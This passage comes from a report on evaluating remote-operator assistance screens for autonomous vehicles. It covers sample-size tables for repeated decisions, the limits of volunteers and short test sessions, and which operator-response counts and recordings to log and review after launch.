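| Decisions per person | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
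|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 28 | 36 | 60 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 28 | 55 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 24 | 53 |

Asking each person to make more than about ten decisions hardly reduces the number of people needed. With *ρ* at 0.2, each group would need at least 20 people even if each person made a thousand decisions.

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values of *ρ* lie between 0 and 0.20, but those values come from groups of different people. Repeated measurements of one person can be more alike. For example, *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development* gives a *ρ* of 0.57 for 13 measurements per child. A person's decisions probably vary more than a child's weight does, but a company should still estimate *ρ* from a small pilot.

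If each person sees only one wrong reason, the test needs 100 people in each group, which may be more operators than a company has. The company could instead show each operator one wrong reason a week for five weeks. Wrong reasons would still be rare, and at a *ρ* of 0.2, 36 people per group would be enough.

The scenes also need to vary. Testing a hundred people with the same van can show how operators handle that van, but not how they handle wrong reasons in general.

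### Why a service may do worse than its test

Participants may prefer a version that doesn't help them. In Colley and colleagues' takeover study, the people who felt best informed knew little about the scene. Preferences still matter because operators have to use the screen all day, but testers should report them separately from speed and quality.

Practice can also make a request look better than it is. In *ROADS*, Colley and colleagues let participants practise on the test scenario. The researchers varied the order of the conditions, which stops practice from favouring one method but doesn't show how people would handle an unfamiliar scene. The final test of a request should use scenes that neither the participants nor the designers have worked with.

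Volunteers are easier to recruit than operators, but they differ in ways that can affect the results. Mutzenich cites research in which novice drivers took up to eight seconds longer than experienced ones to gain awareness during a takeover. Her own participants' knowledge of the highway code varied so much that she removed questions that depended on exact rules. Novices may benefit from a full explanation that an operator who sees double-parked vans every day would skip. Months of good recommendations can also make operators complacent, so volunteers may catch more mistakes. Volunteers are good enough for finding confusing labels, but the final comparison needs trained staff.

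Short sessions don't show the effects of fatigue and routine. Participants in *ROADS* handled 30 requests in a session that lasted about 80 minutes, including the introduction and questionnaires. In Anthropic's experiment, people who had already seen many prompts were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command. A company can test for these effects by adding recorded requests to normal shifts over several weeks. The answers to recorded requests must never reach a vehicle, and a real car that is waiting should always take priority over a recording.

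### What to log after launch

For every request, the service should store the reason for it, the facts and options on the screen, their order, and any recommendation. It should also store when the request opened, when and what the operator answered, what the vehicle did next, and the software version. Without a record of the screen, nobody can later tell whether an operator ignored the right option or was never shown it.

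| What to count | Sign of trouble | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to the stated reason | Wrong reasons cost more time than right ones save | Report only what the car detected |
| "None of these", and the action that followed | The same action keeps following | Add it to the list |
| Extra camera views | Operators keep opening the same one for the same reason | Show it automatically |
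| New requests from the same car within five minutes | The first answer often fails | Clarify what each option does |
| Cancelled manoeuvres | One option accounts for most of them | Add a preview or reword the label |
| Time taken to accept a recommendation | Operators accept almost at once, even in hard scenes | Remove the mark |

Small changes in these counts may be due to chance. If operators reject the list in 8% of requests on average, and there are 500 requests a week, the weekly rate will usually fall between about 5.5% and 10.5%, so a week at 12% is worth investigating.

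The counts miss wrong answers that nobody notices, so experts should also review a random sample of recordings. If they find no dangerous answers in 300 recordings, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number reviewed). That rate is too high for school buses, so the company should check every answer that lets a car pass one.

The company should test again after some changes, without waiting for the counts to get worse. A software update can remove the easy requests and leave operators with different problems, as happened at Motional when its vehicles got better at avoiding stationary obstacles. A new city may have different rules about solid lines, and a larger vehicle may not fit past the van. The company can rerun its old scenes to check that nothing has become worse, but it also needs new scenes from the updated service.

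A single dangerous answer should prompt an immediate review, even if every count looks normal. The operator in Austin wrongly answered a two-part question about school buses, and if other cars send the same question, another operator could make the same mistake the next morning.
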